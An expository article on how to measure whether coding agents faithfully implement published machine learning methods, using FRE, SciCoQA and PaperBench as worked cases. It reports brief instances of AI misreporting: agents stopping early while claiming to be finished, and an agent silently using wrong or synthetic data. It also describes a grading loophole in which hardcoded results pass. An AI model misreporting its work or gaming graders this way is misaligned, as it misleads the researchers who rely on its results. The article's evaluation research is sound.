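# Measuring whether coding agents implement published machine learning methods faithfully

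## Code that runs and code that implements the method

A coding agent is a language model that repeatedly reads files, writes code and runs commands until it reports that the task is done. Researchers now give these agents published machine learning papers and ask for a working program so that they can check a paper's results, compare its method with a newer one, or build on the method. All of these uses need a faithful implementation, meaning code that does what the paper's method description requires but may vary in details the description leaves open.

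An agent that fails to implement a method may write a program that crashes, or one that runs to the end and prints plausible numbers but computes something else. The second program is runnable but wrong, and its fault is a semantic error, a mistake in what the code computes. *LLM-Powered Silent Bug Fuzzing in Deep Learning Libraries* (2026), a software-testing paper on the libraries that machine learning programs use, makes a similar distinction between crash bugs, which end in an exception, a hang or a memory error, and silent bugs, which cause wrong behaviour without any alarm. The distinction matters for research agents. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) argue in *Autonomous Research Agents* that it is no longer enough to ask whether an agent can finish a research task, because outsiders also need a way to check the resulting claims.

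### What a method description contains

*Unsupervised Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning via Functional Reward Encodings* (Frans, Park et al., 2024) illustrates the parts of a method description. It proposes functional reward encoding (FRE), a method for reinforcement learning, in which a program learns to act so as to collect reward. An FRE system first trains on recorded behaviour without rewards. Later, a user supplies example states with their rewards, and the system has to perform that task well without further training. An encoder network turns 32 state–reward pairs into a vector z that represents the task, and the policy, the network that picks actions, takes z as an extra input.

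The paper's equations define what training should optimise. For FRE, this is the sum, over eight further state–reward pairs, of how well a decoder network predicts each reward from z, minus a penalty, weighted by a factor β of 0.01, for how far z departs from a standard Gaussian distribution. Pseudocode gives the order of operations: draw a random reward function, draw states, update the encoder, repeat until it converges, and only then train the policy. A table in the appendix lists the hyperparameters, the settings a researcher fixes before training, such as a batch size of 512 and a learning rate of 0.0001. The evaluation protocol determines what the final score means. In the AntMaze benchmark, a simulated ant robot starts in the centre of a maze, has 2,000 time steps, and reaches its goal when it comes within a distance of 2.

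These parts do not always match. The FRE pseudocode trains the encoder "while not converged", whereas the appendix gives a number of steps (150,000, or a million for two of the benchmarks). The equation sums the prediction term over the eight pairs, whereas the prose describes minimising mean-squared error. A programmer who takes "mean" to cover the eight pairs as well will divide that term by eight. Both versions train, but the penalty's relative weight is eight times larger in the second. Such silence or ambiguity in a paper about a choice that the code has to make is called underspecification.

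Papers omit some details by design. According to the reviewer guidelines at NeurIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences, a superbly written paper gives enough information "for an expert reader to reproduce its results", and an expert reader fills in many missing details from habit. A conference checklist reprinted in *Breaking the Grid* (2026) asks authors to disclose the information needed to reproduce the main experimental results, to the extent that it affects the paper's main claims. A paper can therefore leave out details that don't affect those claims, but an implementation must still specify them.

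### What the agent does with it

*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of replications from scratch, gave each agent the paper, a sheet of clarifications, a command shell, a Python tool, a web browser and a file reader. The agent then worked in a loop until it chose to stop or ran out of time. In such a loop, the model reads part of the paper, writes a file, runs it, reads the output and edits the file.

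When an agent runs its code, the output is mostly information about crashes. If two arrays have incompatible shapes, an error message identifies the line and the agent fixes it, but a wrong sign on one term of the loss function produces no message. Repeatedly running and fixing the code therefore removes crashes far more reliably than semantic errors, and it includes no comparison with the paper unless the agent builds one.

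Bugs are harder to notice in machine learning code than in most software. A sorting routine with a bug returns a list that is visibly out of order, but *torchtest2* (Gwardys, 2026) describes machine learning code as a numerical program whose correct output is unknown. Nobody knows in advance what accuracy a new network should reach, and training will lower almost any loss, including a wrong one. Gwardys lists typical bugs: a layer that is defined but never called, an optimizer that is missing some of the parameters it should update, and a recurrent layer that treats the batch dimension as the time dimension. In each case the model still trains, but worse than it should. Karpathy (2019) made the same point earlier to practitioners in *A Recipe for Training Neural Networks*, writing that a misconfigured network throws an exception "only if you're lucky", but that it usually trains and silently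 works a bit worse.

A wrong data split is worse because it can raise the score. If some test examples end up in the training set, the network is tested partly on examples it was trained on, and the program reports a higher score than the method would earn with a correct split. An agent that uses the score to check its implementation will be falsely reassured.

An agent that has understood a paper can still implement its method incorrectly. *PRBench* (2026), a benchmark built on physics papers, includes a case in which the agent correctly described the equations for electrons escaping from an atom in a strong laser field in its notes, then inverted a threshold condition in the code. The simulation left out the dominant ionization channels, but it ran to completion and its output looked plausible.

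The library that Gwardys presents runs 18 general sanity checks on a single batch, testing for instance whether every trainable parameter receives a gradient and whether one example's output depends on the other examples in the batch. These checks catch broken networks but don't test whether the code implements the intended method, so a network with none of these faults passes them all even if it follows a different method from the paper's.

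### A worked example: 32 reward bins

The FRE encoder sorts each reward into a bin and looks up that bin's learned vector, called an embedding. Frans and colleagues describe how the sorting is done only by saying that the reward is "discretized according to magnitude". Their hyperparameter table lists 32 reward embeddings.

PaperBench has a more exact version. Its graders work from a rubric, a weighted tree of requirements, and mark each of the lowest items, the leaves, pass or fail. One leaf for the FRE paper asks for 32 bins, produced by rescaling the reward to [0, 1], multiplying by 32 and "flooring to the nearest integer". The wording is itself a little muddled, since flooring always goes down and "nearest" belongs to rounding. Read as flooring, with u for the rescaled reward, it gives

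bin = floor(32 × u).

For u = 0.49, 32 × u is 15.68, which floors to bin 15. An agent that writes `round` instead of `floor` gets bin 16. Row 16 exists, so the lookup succeeds, the encoder trains and the program prints a score. The error puts a reward one bin too high whenever the fractional part of 32 × u is above one half, which happens for about half of the rewards if they are spread evenly over the range.

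When u = 1, the product is exactly 32, and flooring leaves it at 32. A table of 32 rows, numbered from 0 as is usual in code, ends at row 31. Bin 32 would be a 33rd bin, so the rule as written does not produce the 32 bins specified in the same sentence.

Rewards of exactly 1 can be expected in FRE. A third of the training rewards come from small random neural networks, and Frans and colleagues clip the output of these networks to between −1 and 1, so every output above 1 becomes exactly 1. That reward rescales to u = 1 if the agent maps the range from −1 to 1 onto [0, 1]. If the agent instead rescales each batch by its own smallest and largest reward, which the leaf does not rule out, the largest reward in every batch becomes u = 1. Rounding makes the overflow more common, because every u above 63/64 then goes to bin 32.

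The result depends on the software library. NumPy, the standard Python library for arrays, raises an error when a program looks up a row that does not exist, and the agent will notice and fix it. JAX is a similar library for graphics processors and other accelerators. Its guide, *The Sharp Bits*, explains that raising an error on that hardware can be difficult or impossible, so an ordinary lookup beyond the end returns the last row, and bin 32 is treated as bin 31 without warning. JAX's `take` function by default returns "not a number" for a missing row of decimal values, which can spread through the arithmetic into the loss without stopping the program.

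A careful programmer can fix this in several ways. Capping the bin number at 31 works, and JAX's silent lookup does the same by accident. Adding a 33rd row also works. A third option is to multiply by 31 and round, which gives exactly 32 bins and puts 0.49 in bin 15, as flooring does, but with different bin boundaries. This option is consistent with everything quoted above from the paper but doesn't match the literal wording of the leaf, which the agent never sees. Whether a grader should fail it is part of a wider dispute over what counts as faithful when a paper omits details.

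### The runnable-but-wrong gap

Let r be the share of attempts that run and f the share that are faithful, where an attempt has to run in order to count as faithful. The runnable-but-wrong gap is

r − f,

and the chance that a program is wrong, given that it runs, is

(r − f) / r.

Suppose an agent makes 100 attempts, of which 80 run and 50 of those are faithful. The gap between the two rates is 0.80 − 0.50 = 0.30. Somebody who already has a running program from this agent cares more about the share of running programs that are unfaithful, which is 0.30 / 0.80, or 37.5%. A weaker agent with 40 running programs and 10 faithful ones has the same gap of 0.30, but 75% of its running programs are unfaithful. An agent whose programs all crash has a gap of zero, so a small gap alone doesn't show that an agent performs well.

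Studies also use different denominators when they report silent errors, so readers need to know the denominator to interpret the figure. If the first agent made one attempt at each task, its 30 wrong programs are 30% of all tasks, 37.5% of the attempts that run, and 60% of the 50 failures (20 crashes and 30 silent errors). In symbols, the last share is (r − f) / (1 − f). Two papers could therefore report 30% and 60% for the same agent. Where a study allows several attempts per task, the figure can also depend on whether a task counts as solved when any one attempt succeeds.

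Measuring r is easy because the computer reports whether a program crashed. Measuring f requires judging what the code does, and mistakes in that judgement change the measured gap. The gap will be too small if the checker overlooks semantic errors and counts wrong programs as faithful, and too large if it rejects legitimate variants.

### Five kinds of evidence

Researchers have tried five ways of getting at f, and the rounding slip in FRE would fare differently under each.

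With a rubric, a human expert or a model grader (a language model that grades in the expert's place) checks the leaves one at a time. Because the rubric has a leaf about flooring, the grader can mark the slip as a failure, provided the grader opens the right file and notices the wrong function.

An equivalence test runs the agent's code and the code released with the paper (the reference implementation) on the same inputs and compares the outputs. Some researchers delete one function, called the masked function, from the reference implementation and have the agent rewrite it. The test can miss errors if its inputs don't reveal them. For example, if the agent's code rounds 32u down when the method rounds it to the nearest integer, a test on u = 0.49 exposes the error, but a test on u = 0.25 does not, because 32u is exactly 8. The reference implementation can also be unreliable, as Starace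 and colleagues note that authors' codebases are often incomplete or contain bugs. A pass may also reflect memory if the model saw the paper's code or the test answers during training, which is called contamination.

A third approach is to compare the code with the text. In the social sciences, *Read the Paper, Write the Code* (2026) does this with a checker that takes an agent's code and a summary of the method and returns verdicts such as "consistent", "contradicts" and "omission". If neither the summary nor the code addresses a point, the verdict is "consistent". A check against the FRE paper's own wording would have no basis for flagging rounding, because rounding does not contradict "discretized according to magnitude".

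A result match is agreement, within a stated tolerance, between a number the agent's run produced and the number in the paper. Frans and colleagues report 48.8 ± 6 for reaching goals in AntMaze, and a shift of one bin in half the rewards would probably change the score by less than that margin. When the numbers don't match, the difference alone does not identify the line of code responsible. In one run in *RECLAIM* (2026), for example, an agent's copy of a baseline method scored 54.21% where the paper had 61.4%. Even a perfect match needs a provenance audit, which traces the reported number back to the run that produced it. *Coding-agents can replicate scientific machine learning papers* (2026) requires this, counting a target as matched only once the agent has linked it to, among other things, its reconstruction of the method, a successful run and a record of where the number came from.

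A study can also start from working research code and ask the agent to change it. An agent told to increase the number of bins from 32 to 64 in a correct FRE codebase would inherit the flooring rule, and might never have to make the choice that the agent working from the paper got wrong.

| Kind of evidence | What it shows | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Replication from scratch, graded by rubric | Which listed requirements a grader finds in the attempt | Requirements nobody listed; errors the grader overlooks |
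| Tests against the authors' code | Whether outputs agree on the chosen inputs | Behaviour on other inputs; bugs that both programs share |
| Comparison of code with the paper's text | Steps that the code contradicts or leaves out | Choices the paper never mentions; faults that appear only at run time |
| Matching of reported numbers | Whether a result falls within the tolerance | Errors too small to move the result, or that cancel out |
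| Changes to existing research code | Whether the agent can carry out a described change in working code | Whether it could have built the rest from the paper |

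## What counts as faithful when the paper leaves things out

No paper specifies every decision needed to implement its method, so the implementer has to make the missing ones and the grader has to judge them. Graders have compared these choices with four things: the paper's text, the authors' released code, the authors' account of what they meant, and the result the paper claims.

### Four standards and one missing schedule

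A learning-rate schedule changes the size of a network's updates during training. Suppose a paper reports training for 100,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.0003 and never mentions a schedule. The authors' released code raises the rate from zero to 0.0003 over the first 1,000 steps (a warm-up) and then lowers it back to zero along a cosine curve. The authors, asked by email, say they wanted the warm-up but forgot to remove the cosine decay, which came from an older project. The paper claims that the method beats a baseline by two points of accuracy.

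Suppose four agents implement the paper, and their programs differ only in the learning rate schedule. The program with a constant rate scores below the baseline, and the other three beat the baseline by about two points.

| Schedule in the agent's program | Text, read strictly | Authors' code | What the authors say they meant | Paper's claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant rate | pass | fail | fail | fail |
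| Warm-up, then cosine decay | fail | pass | fail | pass |
| Warm-up, then constant rate | fail | fail | pass | pass |
| Rate halved every 20,000 steps | fail | fail | fail | pass |

No program passes everywhere, and the one that follows the text most closely is the only one that fails to support the claim.

The first column depends on how the grader treats details the paper leaves out. A strict grader takes a single number to mean a constant rate, while a lenient one assumes the paper leaves the schedule to the programmer and passes all four programs. The lenient reading fits the usual idea of a faithful implementation, but a grader who uses it can't fail a silly choice that ruins the result unless the paper rules that choice out.

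The authors' code is the easiest standard to automate. At step 50,500, halfway through the decay, the authors' program uses a rate of 0.00015 and the constant-rate program still uses 0.0003, so a simple comparison detects the difference. But this standard also requires agents to reproduce every accident in the authors' code, including the decay they forgot to remove.

Asking the authors removes such accidents, if they answer and remember what they intended. But nobody else can check what they intended, and authors who have seen the results may be tempted to recall the version that worked.

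The claim standard suits a reader who mainly wants to know whether the method works. It is a poor test of the code, because a program that trains on some of its test examples may also beat the baseline, and a perfect implementation fails if the paper's claim is false.

### How much papers leave open

In the largest hands-on study, *A Step Toward Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning Research* (2019), Raff single-handedly tried to implement 255 papers from 1984 to 2017 without looking at the authors' code, and succeeded with 162 (63.5%). Success usually meant confirming at least 75% of a paper's claims, with some latitude. For example, Raff counted a speed-up of 300 times as close enough to a claimed 700, and as a last resort accepted a result within 10% of the reported number. Because this is the claim standard, the 93 failures don't necessarily mean that 93 papers had incomplete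 descriptions, though Raff rarely suspected that a paper's results were false.

Raff also tested whether 26 features of each paper were associated with success. Neither the year of publication nor the release of code had a detectable association. Success was more common for papers that specified their hyperparameters and less common for papers with many equations per page. It was also more common for papers with detailed pseudocode or none at all, and less common for those whose pseudocode was a terse list of steps that required looking elsewhere for details. Readability had the strongest association, but Raff measured it by the number of readings needed before the implementation seemed complete, so readability and success partly measure the same difficulty.

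Raff kept no record of why each attempt failed, so the paper's list of causes is from memory: unclear notation, missing steps, gradients left for the reader to derive, and "minor" details that turned out to matter a lot. The correspondence with authors is better evidence. For 50 papers, Raff wrote to the authors. Raff reproduced 22 of the 26 papers whose authors replied, but only one of the 24 whose authors did not. The replies may have supplied information the papers lacked, but Raff points out that a reply may also have motivated the implementer to keep going, and authors who answer email may simply write clearer papers.

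Five years later, Gundersen, Cappelen and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Open Science in AI*, did count the problems they met. They chose 30 highly cited papers, dropped eight that needed data or hardware they could not get, and spent up to 40 hours trying to reproduce each of the other 22. They reproduced at least part of six of the seven papers that came with code and data, but only five of the 15 that came with data alone. The most common problem was an ambiguous description of the implementation, which they met 12 times. The description of the experiment was ambiguous seven times, and parameters were missing six times.

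Ambiguity about the implementation was the most common problem, but Gundersen and colleagues found that it was only weakly associated with failure. The associations were much stronger for a dataset that differed from the one in the paper and for an unexplained split into training and test data. None of these estimates can be precise, because the analysis covers 20 types of problem and only 22 papers. They also list lack of time as a reason for incomplete results on 12 papers, so released code may help partly because it saves weeks of programming.

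Documentation has improved since these papers were published. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues, 2026) used language models to search 56,800 papers from five leading conferences for seven items: code, open datasets, data splits, pseudocode, hardware, software versions and experimental setup. Between 2014 and 2024, the share of empirical papers with both code and open data rose from 11% to 64%. The share with at least five of the seven items rose from 8% to 43%, but only 1.7% had all seven in 2024.

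Coakley and colleagues also estimate that 64% of the 2024 papers are reproducible, without trying to reproduce any of them. They applied the success rates from Gundersen's 22 papers to the shares of 2024 papers with code and data. Checking whether a paper includes an item also doesn't show whether the item is good enough. The FRE paper, for example, has pseudocode and a table of hyperparameters but doesn't specify the reward-binning rule.

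A more direct question is whether a competent programmer could build the method from its description. *IdeaAMBIG* (Ma, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) calls a description ready if the programmer does not have to make unsupported assumptions about the core method. It is not ready if two competent programmers could make materially different choices and nothing indicates which one the authors intended. Routine hyperparameters may stay open, so the missing schedule above would probably not count as a defect unless the schedule were part of the paper's contribution.

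Ma and colleagues collected 163 real gaps, each with a documented answer: 121 from GitHub issues (public threads in which users report problems with code) and 42 from published reproducibility reports. In one, "activated parameters" had more than one possible meaning, which left the size of a baseline network undetermined. The collection shows that such gaps delay real programmers, but it can't show how common they are, because Ma and colleagues went looking for them. Their closest estimate of a rate comes from 24 research proposals written by language models and later implemented by experts, seven of which had a gap of this kind. None of these four studies measured the same rate for published papers.

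### How benchmarks fill the gaps

PaperBench dealt with underspecification mostly before any agent started work. Starace and colleagues kept only papers with enough detail for a replication from scratch, screening them first with a language model and then by reading them. They contacted the research teams behind 42 papers, and 20 agreed to help. One author of each paper worked through drafts of the rubric with them, and the author's answers went into the addendum, a sheet of clarifications for the agent that also lists the parts of the paper it can ignore.

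Using the shared addendum is the fairest form of the authors'-intention standard, because the authors state their intentions in writing before the attempt and the agent can read them. Some papers also have a judge-only addendum with reference information for the grader. The agent sees neither this addendum nor the rubric, so it can only guess at any requirement in them that doesn't follow from the paper or the shared addendum. The flooring rule for FRE may be one such requirement.

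Starace and colleagues accept that other versions of their rubrics would be "no less valid". They also do not expect the original authors' codebases to earn full marks, because that code has gaps and bugs. A program could therefore match the original code line by line and still lose points in PaperBench.

PaperBench's selection of papers makes the task easier than ordinary replication. All 20 papers passed a filter for detail and had an author willing to answer questions, and in Raff's sample, papers with responsive authors were far easier to reproduce. PaperBench results should not be applied to papers that give little detail and have unresponsive authors.

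*RECLAIM* is closer to the claim standard. An agent may reach the target number by any faithful route, and a new strategy can score as high as the original one. A model runs a provenance audit and checks the protocol, data split and scale to stop agents from reaching the number illegitimately. An agent that fills a gap in the paper differently from the authors can still pass if its result is within the tolerance.

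### When the released code disagrees with the paper

The authors' code would settle most of these questions if it always matched the paper, but *SciCoQA* (Baumgärtner and Gurevych, 2026) collects cases where it does not. *SciCoQA* defines a discrepancy as a conflict between the paper and the code that is meaningful enough that the code does not faithfully reproduce the published method. It excludes bugs unrelated to the paper's description, default hyperparameters that a user can reset to the paper's values, and standard engineering such as a small term added to a denominator for numerical stability.

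The real cases come from GitHub issues and reproduction reports. Baumgärtner and Gurevych downloaded 10,636 issues from 1,890 repositories linked to papers. A small language model picked out 232 candidates, and 59 remained after a manual check. They also took 171 reports by researchers who had tried to reproduce a published paper, used GPT-5 to extract 132 candidates, and kept 65. GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro then checked every case against the paper and the code, and Baumgärtner and Gurevych settled the disagreements. This left 92 discrepancies, 42 from issues and 50 from reports, across 72 papers. Some of the repositories are reimplementations by people who didn't write the paper, which Baumgärtner and Gurevych kept because researchers may build on those too.

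To get more cases, including some from outside computer science, they had GPT-5 make small edits to the repositories of 204 papers so that the code no longer matched the paper. This produced 543 synthetic discrepancies. The table lists the three types of discrepancy, with real examples.

| Type | Real cases | Example | Share found by Gemini 3.1 Pro, real and synthetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference: the code does something other than what the paper describes | 51 | The paper penalises negative values of a quantity; the code penalises positive ones | 56.4% |
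| Paper omission: the code has an important component that the paper lacks | 29 | The code squeezes two coefficients into the range 0 to 1; the paper has no such limit | 41.9% |
| Code omission: the code lacks a step that the paper describes | 12 | The paper adds up gradients over several local updates; the code stops after one | 62.7% |

Baumgärtner and Gurevych also sorted the cases by the part of the research they affect: algorithm, model, loss, evaluation, data or training. About half of the real cases affected the algorithm or the loss.

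These differences are large. In the penalty example, the paper's formula squares ξ when it is negative and gives 0 otherwise. For ξ = −2, the formula gives 4 and the code gives 0. For ξ = 3, the formula gives 0 and the code gives 9. In another repository, the paper defines a model's confidence as the share of its sampled answers that are correct, but the code takes the maximum of the correctness scores instead of their mean. If three of ten answers are correct, the paper's confidence is 0.3 and the code's is 1.

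The benchmark then tests whether models can find the discrepancies. Each model receives the paper and the repository in one prompt and lists any conflicts between them, and a second model checks whether any item on the list matches a known discrepancy. On a hand-labelled sample, the second model agreed well with the researchers, with an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 87.5%. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5 Mini did best of the 22 models on the real discrepancies, each finding 46.7%. GPT-5 found 70.0% of the synthetic ones, but it had also written them. The newest model tested dates from February 2026, so current models may well do better.

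Paper omissions were the hardest type for most of the stronger models. For the other two types, the model can check a sentence from the paper against the code. A paper omission has no such sentence, so the model has to work out which of many unmentioned details matter. The prompt may have made this harder, because it tells models not to count missing information such as hyperparameters.

Models also found fewer discrepancies when the input was long. GPT-5 found 77.5% of them when the last relevant file came within the first 32,000 tokens (word fragments) of the prompt, and 50.7% when it came after 131,000. Most of the leading models did worst on the newest papers, which suggests that they partly relied on seeing older papers in training. Without the paper in the prompt, the eight best models still found an average of 20.8% of the real cases, down from 39.9%. Memory may not explain all of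 the 20.8%, because some repositories summarise the paper in their documentation.

The known cases were only a fraction of the total. Baumgärtner and Gurevych checked by hand the other discrepancies that three models had reported in 20 of the papers. After adding the known cases and removing minor ones, they had 129 discrepancies, more than six per paper. GPT-5 was right about 88.0% of the discrepancies it reported but found only 51.2% of the 129. All 20 papers were in the collection because somebody had already found a problem, so the average can't be generalized to other papers. But the results suggest that papers with one discrepancy reported by users often have several more.

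This is a serious problem for any test that treats released code as correct. Suppose a benchmark builder masks the function that computes the penalty on ξ. An agent that implements the paper's formula fails, while one that remembers the released repository from training passes. When the paper omits a component that the code includes, an agent working from the text can't know about it unless the surrounding code reveals it. When the code omits a step that the paper asks for, an agent fails for including it. In all three cases the test undercounts faithful programs and makes the runnable-but-wrong gap look larger than it is. Builders can compare each masked function with the paper before using it, but a model that misses about half of the known discrepancies can't do this for them.

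Such conflicts also come up in ordinary use of coding agents. Suwannik (2026), in *Applying an Agentic Coding Tool for Improving Published Algorithm Implementations*, asked Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to reproduce one result from each of eleven papers in different fields and then improve on it. In some cases the published code differed from the paper's description. The repository for a pattern mining paper produced a different number of patterns than the paper reported, and Suwannik suspects that the published code was not the version evaluated in the paper. A network security paper relied on a proprietary simulator, so the agent built a simplified substitute and tested it on 50 networks instead of the paper's 200. The original code could not serve as a standard in that case because the simulator was not public.

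### Whether a gap in the paper excuses the agent

It seems unfair to blame an agent for departing from the authors' choice when the paper doesn't state it. Ma and colleagues provide the best evidence for this view. They took 20 components of research code, removed one important detail from the description of each, and had OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol write the component without access to the paper or the original code. Of the 20 programs, 14 ran and six implemented the intended detail. When the researchers supplied the missing detail, 19 ran and 18 were right, so the model was able to write nearly all of the components from a complete description.

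Nine of the first 20 programs passed all the tests that Ma and colleagues had prepared, so at least three passed without the intended detail. The sample is small and the researchers chose which details to remove, so the 40-point figure is not an estimate for real papers. But the experiment shows that an omission in the description can lead a capable model to write code that runs but is wrong.

A paper's omissions excuse an agent's choices only on the details left out. An agent that inverts a threshold given in the paper, as one did in PRBench, has made an error even on the loosest reading. Even when the paper omits a detail, if nearly everyone in the field handles it the same way, an expert reader will fill it in correctly, and a grader can reasonably expect the same of an agent.

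The agent could have disclosed its choice, which is a good reply to the excuse. In the schedule example, it could state in one line of its report that the paper gives no schedule and that the program uses a constant rate. Disclosure doesn't make the choice correct, but it lets a reader who knows better change it quickly. An undisclosed choice may stay hidden until somebody compares the code with the paper. A grader could then fail whatever contradicts the text, accept reasonable choices that the agent disclosed, and take off marks for those it didn't. This seems fairer than any of the four standards on its own, because it holds the agent responsible only for what it could have known.

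An agent can disclose a choice only if it notices making it. When Ma and colleagues asked GPT-5.6-Sol only to describe the gap, it found the right one 40.5% of the time across 163 real gaps. On the benchmark's main measure, which also requires the model to classify the gap correctly, it scored 9.6%, the best of 13 models. When it knew where the gap was, it scored 80.6% on asking for the right information. When judging whole descriptions, it accepted 31% of the incomplete ones and rejected 34% of the complete ones. A list of assumptions from such a model would miss important choices and include some that the paper had settled. However, the models in these tests were only reading descriptions, and an agent may notice more gaps when it has to write the code.

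Suwannik's experience suggests that record-keeping alone won't reveal every choice an agent makes. The prompt required Claude Code to document every run, including its hypothesis, its changes and a comparison with the paper. But the agent sometimes used the wrong dataset files or a synthetic dataset, and did not indicate that its plausible results needed checking. Suwannik did not review the code line by line, so the agent may have made other choices that neither of them noticed.

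## Replication from scratch graded by rubric

A rubric lists what to look for when checking an agent's code for undisclosed choices. The best-known rubrics for machine learning papers are in PaperBench, which Starace and colleagues at OpenAI released in April 2025. Published results for several later systems that turn papers into code include PaperBench scores, and interpreting those scores requires knowing how they are calculated.

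### What the agent hands in

The 20 papers in PaperBench were Spotlight or Oral presentations at the machine learning conference ICML 2024. They cover 12 topics, including reinforcement learning, generative models and probabilistic methods. Besides papers with too little detail, Starace and colleagues excluded those that need several machines at once, a closed model such as GPT-4, or new data from human participants. They also excluded pure theory and papers that mainly present a software library. One machine is in principle enough to repeat the experiments in the remaining papers, though a human expert would need at least several days per paper.

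In the main experiments, the agent had up to 12 hours on a machine with one A10 GPU and internet access. It could not use the authors' code or anyone else's replication, and each paper came with a blacklist of websites. This rule makes the task a replication from scratch. Other benchmarks already test whether an agent can run the authors' released code.

The agent has to submit a repository with a script called `reproduce.sh` that runs all of its experiments from start to finish. Experiments that appear only in a paper's appendix don't count, but the agent has to include any experiment described in the main text, even if some of its details are in the appendix.

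When the agent stops, Starace and colleagues copy the repository to a fresh machine and run the script there, which produces a log and any result files. Running it on a fresh machine reveals whether the program worked only because the agent had installed a package by hand without listing it. It also separates results the script produces from those already in the repository, such as a table the agent filled in by hand.

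### From leaves to a score

The 20 rubrics contain 8,316 leaves. The rubric writers split each requirement until they thought an expert who knew the paper could check each part in less than 15 minutes. They weighted every item in the tree by its importance relative to the other items under the same parent, not by how hard it is to implement.

A leaf scores 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails. The score of a parent is the weighted average of its children's scores:

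parent = (w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + …) / (w₁ + w₂ + …).

Repeating this up the tree gives one number at the root, the Replication Score for that attempt. The benchmark's main score is the average Replication Score over all the papers.

A made-up rubric for the FRE paper, with two branches and six leaves, shows the arithmetic:

- Method (weight 3)
  - The encoder sorts rewards into 32 bins by flooring (weight 1): fail
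  - The loss combines the prediction term and the penalty (weight 2): pass
  - The policy takes z as an input (weight 1): pass
- AntMaze experiment (weight 2)
  - The repository contains code for the evaluation (weight 1): pass
  - The script runs the evaluation and records the scores (weight 1): fail
  - The recorded scores put FRE ahead of a baseline (weight 2): fail

The two branches and the root then score

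method = (1 × 0 + 2 × 1 + 1 × 1) / 4 = 0.75

experiment = (1 × 1 + 1 × 0 + 2 × 0) / 4 = 0.25

root = (3 × 0.75 + 2 × 0.25) / 5 = 0.55.

This attempt earns a Replication Score of 55% although its evaluation never ran. The score measures partial progress, not the share of the paper's results that the attempt reproduced or the probability that the program is faithful. Starace and colleagues chose to measure partial progress because a benchmark that rewarded only matching results would have given nearly every agent in 2025 a score of zero.

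A leaf's share of the final score is the product of the shares along its path. In the small tree, the binning leaf is worth 3/5 × 1/4, or 15% of the total. The real FRE rubric has 437 leaves, so an average leaf is worth about 0.23%. An agent that writes `round` instead of `floor` would lose about that much, which seems reasonable for a minor slip. But an agent that gets the sign of the penalty wrong may also fail only one or two leaves, even though its encoder trains towards the wrong objective. Averaging adds up errors separately, but a single error in a program can invalidate everything that depends on it. A program can therefore score highly and still be unfaithful, and no particular Replication Score separates faithful attempts from unfaithful ones.

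### Three types of leaf

Every leaf is one of three types, illustrated here with examples from the rubric for a paper on predicting which examples a language model will forget. A Code Development leaf tests whether the source code appears to contain a correct implementation of something, such as generating a particular model's predictions on a test set and scoring them by exact match. An Execution leaf tests whether something happened when the script ran, such as one of the paper's forecasting methods running on every listed configuration and saving its scores. A Result Match leaf tests whether the outcome agrees with the paper, such as the forecasting method scoring worse in every setup when one term is removed.

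In the main results, OpenAI's language model o3-mini grades each leaf separately. It receives the paper, the addenda, the leaf, some of the requirements that precede it in the rubric, and files selected according to the leaf's type.

| File | Code Development | Execution | Result Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documentation | yes | yes | yes |
| Source code | yes | yes | no |
| `reproduce.sh` | yes | yes | yes |
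| Log of the clean re-run | no | yes | yes |
| Result files from the clean re-run | no | no | yes |

If the files are too long for the model's input, the grader ranks them by relevance and reads at most ten. For Result Match leaves, it reads only text files that have changed since `reproduce.sh` started. An attempt without that script fails every Execution and Result Match leaf.

The grader therefore marks a Code Development leaf without knowing whether the code crashed, and a Result Match leaf without seeing the code that produced the numbers. Suppose a Python file contains a hardcoded accuracy of 91.2% and the script writes it to a new results file. Because the file has a fresh timestamp, the Result Match grader would have little reason to reject the number. Grading a different leaf might expose the hardcoding, but only if that leaf covers that part of the source code. Starace and colleagues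 acknowledge that they can't rule out loopholes like this.

The leaf types also correspond to different standards of faithfulness. For Code Development leaves, graders compare the code with the paper, including its authors' clarifications. Result Match leaves are closer to the claim standard because, according to the agents' instructions, graders will look for the paper's general trends and allow a reasonable margin of error.

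The 20 rubrics contain 3,674 Code Development leaves, 4,076 Execution leaves and only 566 Result Match leaves. The smallest rubric has 69 leaves, and the largest, for a paper on physics-informed neural networks (networks that solve differential equations), has 1,963. Because both papers count equally in the average, a typical leaf in the small rubric has 28 times the influence of one in the large rubric. The large rubric also holds 1,815 of the Execution leaves, about 45% of the benchmark's total, and a script that crashes on its first line fails all of them.

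For estimating how an agent would do on a new paper, the benchmark's sample size is much closer to 20, its number of papers, than to 8,316, its number of individual requirements. This is because an agent tends to pass or fail the requirements for one paper together. Starace and colleagues defend the small number of papers by pointing to the thousands of requirements, but this correlation makes the defence weak.

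### The 2025 results

Starace and colleagues tested six models, usually with three runs per paper. They used two scaffolds, meaning the prompts and tools around the model. With the basic scaffold, a model could stop at any time, and every model except Claude 3.5 Sonnet often stopped early, claiming that it had finished or had met a problem it couldn't solve. The iterative scaffold removed the option to stop and prompted the model to take one step at a time.

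The table gives the scores in percent. The human row covers only three papers.

| System | Overall | Code Development | Execution | Result Match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, basic | 21.0 | 35.4 | 1.8 | 0.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, iterative | 16.1 | 27.5 | 1.1 | 0.9 |
| o1, basic | 13.2 | 19.5 | 5.7 | 0.0 |
| o1, iterative | 24.4 | 43.3 | 4.5 | 0.0 |
| o1, iterative, 36 hours | 26.0 | 42.4 | 7.4 | 1.4 |
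| ML PhDs, best of three attempts | 41.4 | 72.4 | 20.4 | 8.9 |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 21.0% is the benchmark's original headline result because the basic scaffold was the main setup. The other four models (GPT-4o, o3-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek-R1) scored 6.0% or less with that scaffold. All five models are now old, and their scores are mainly useful as a baseline for later progress.

Changing the scaffold reversed the order of the two best models. It nearly doubled o1's score and lowered Claude's by about five points. Starace and colleagues suspect that their iterative prompts happened to suit OpenAI's models. Each score therefore measures a model together with its scaffold, and a better scaffold might have raised any of them.

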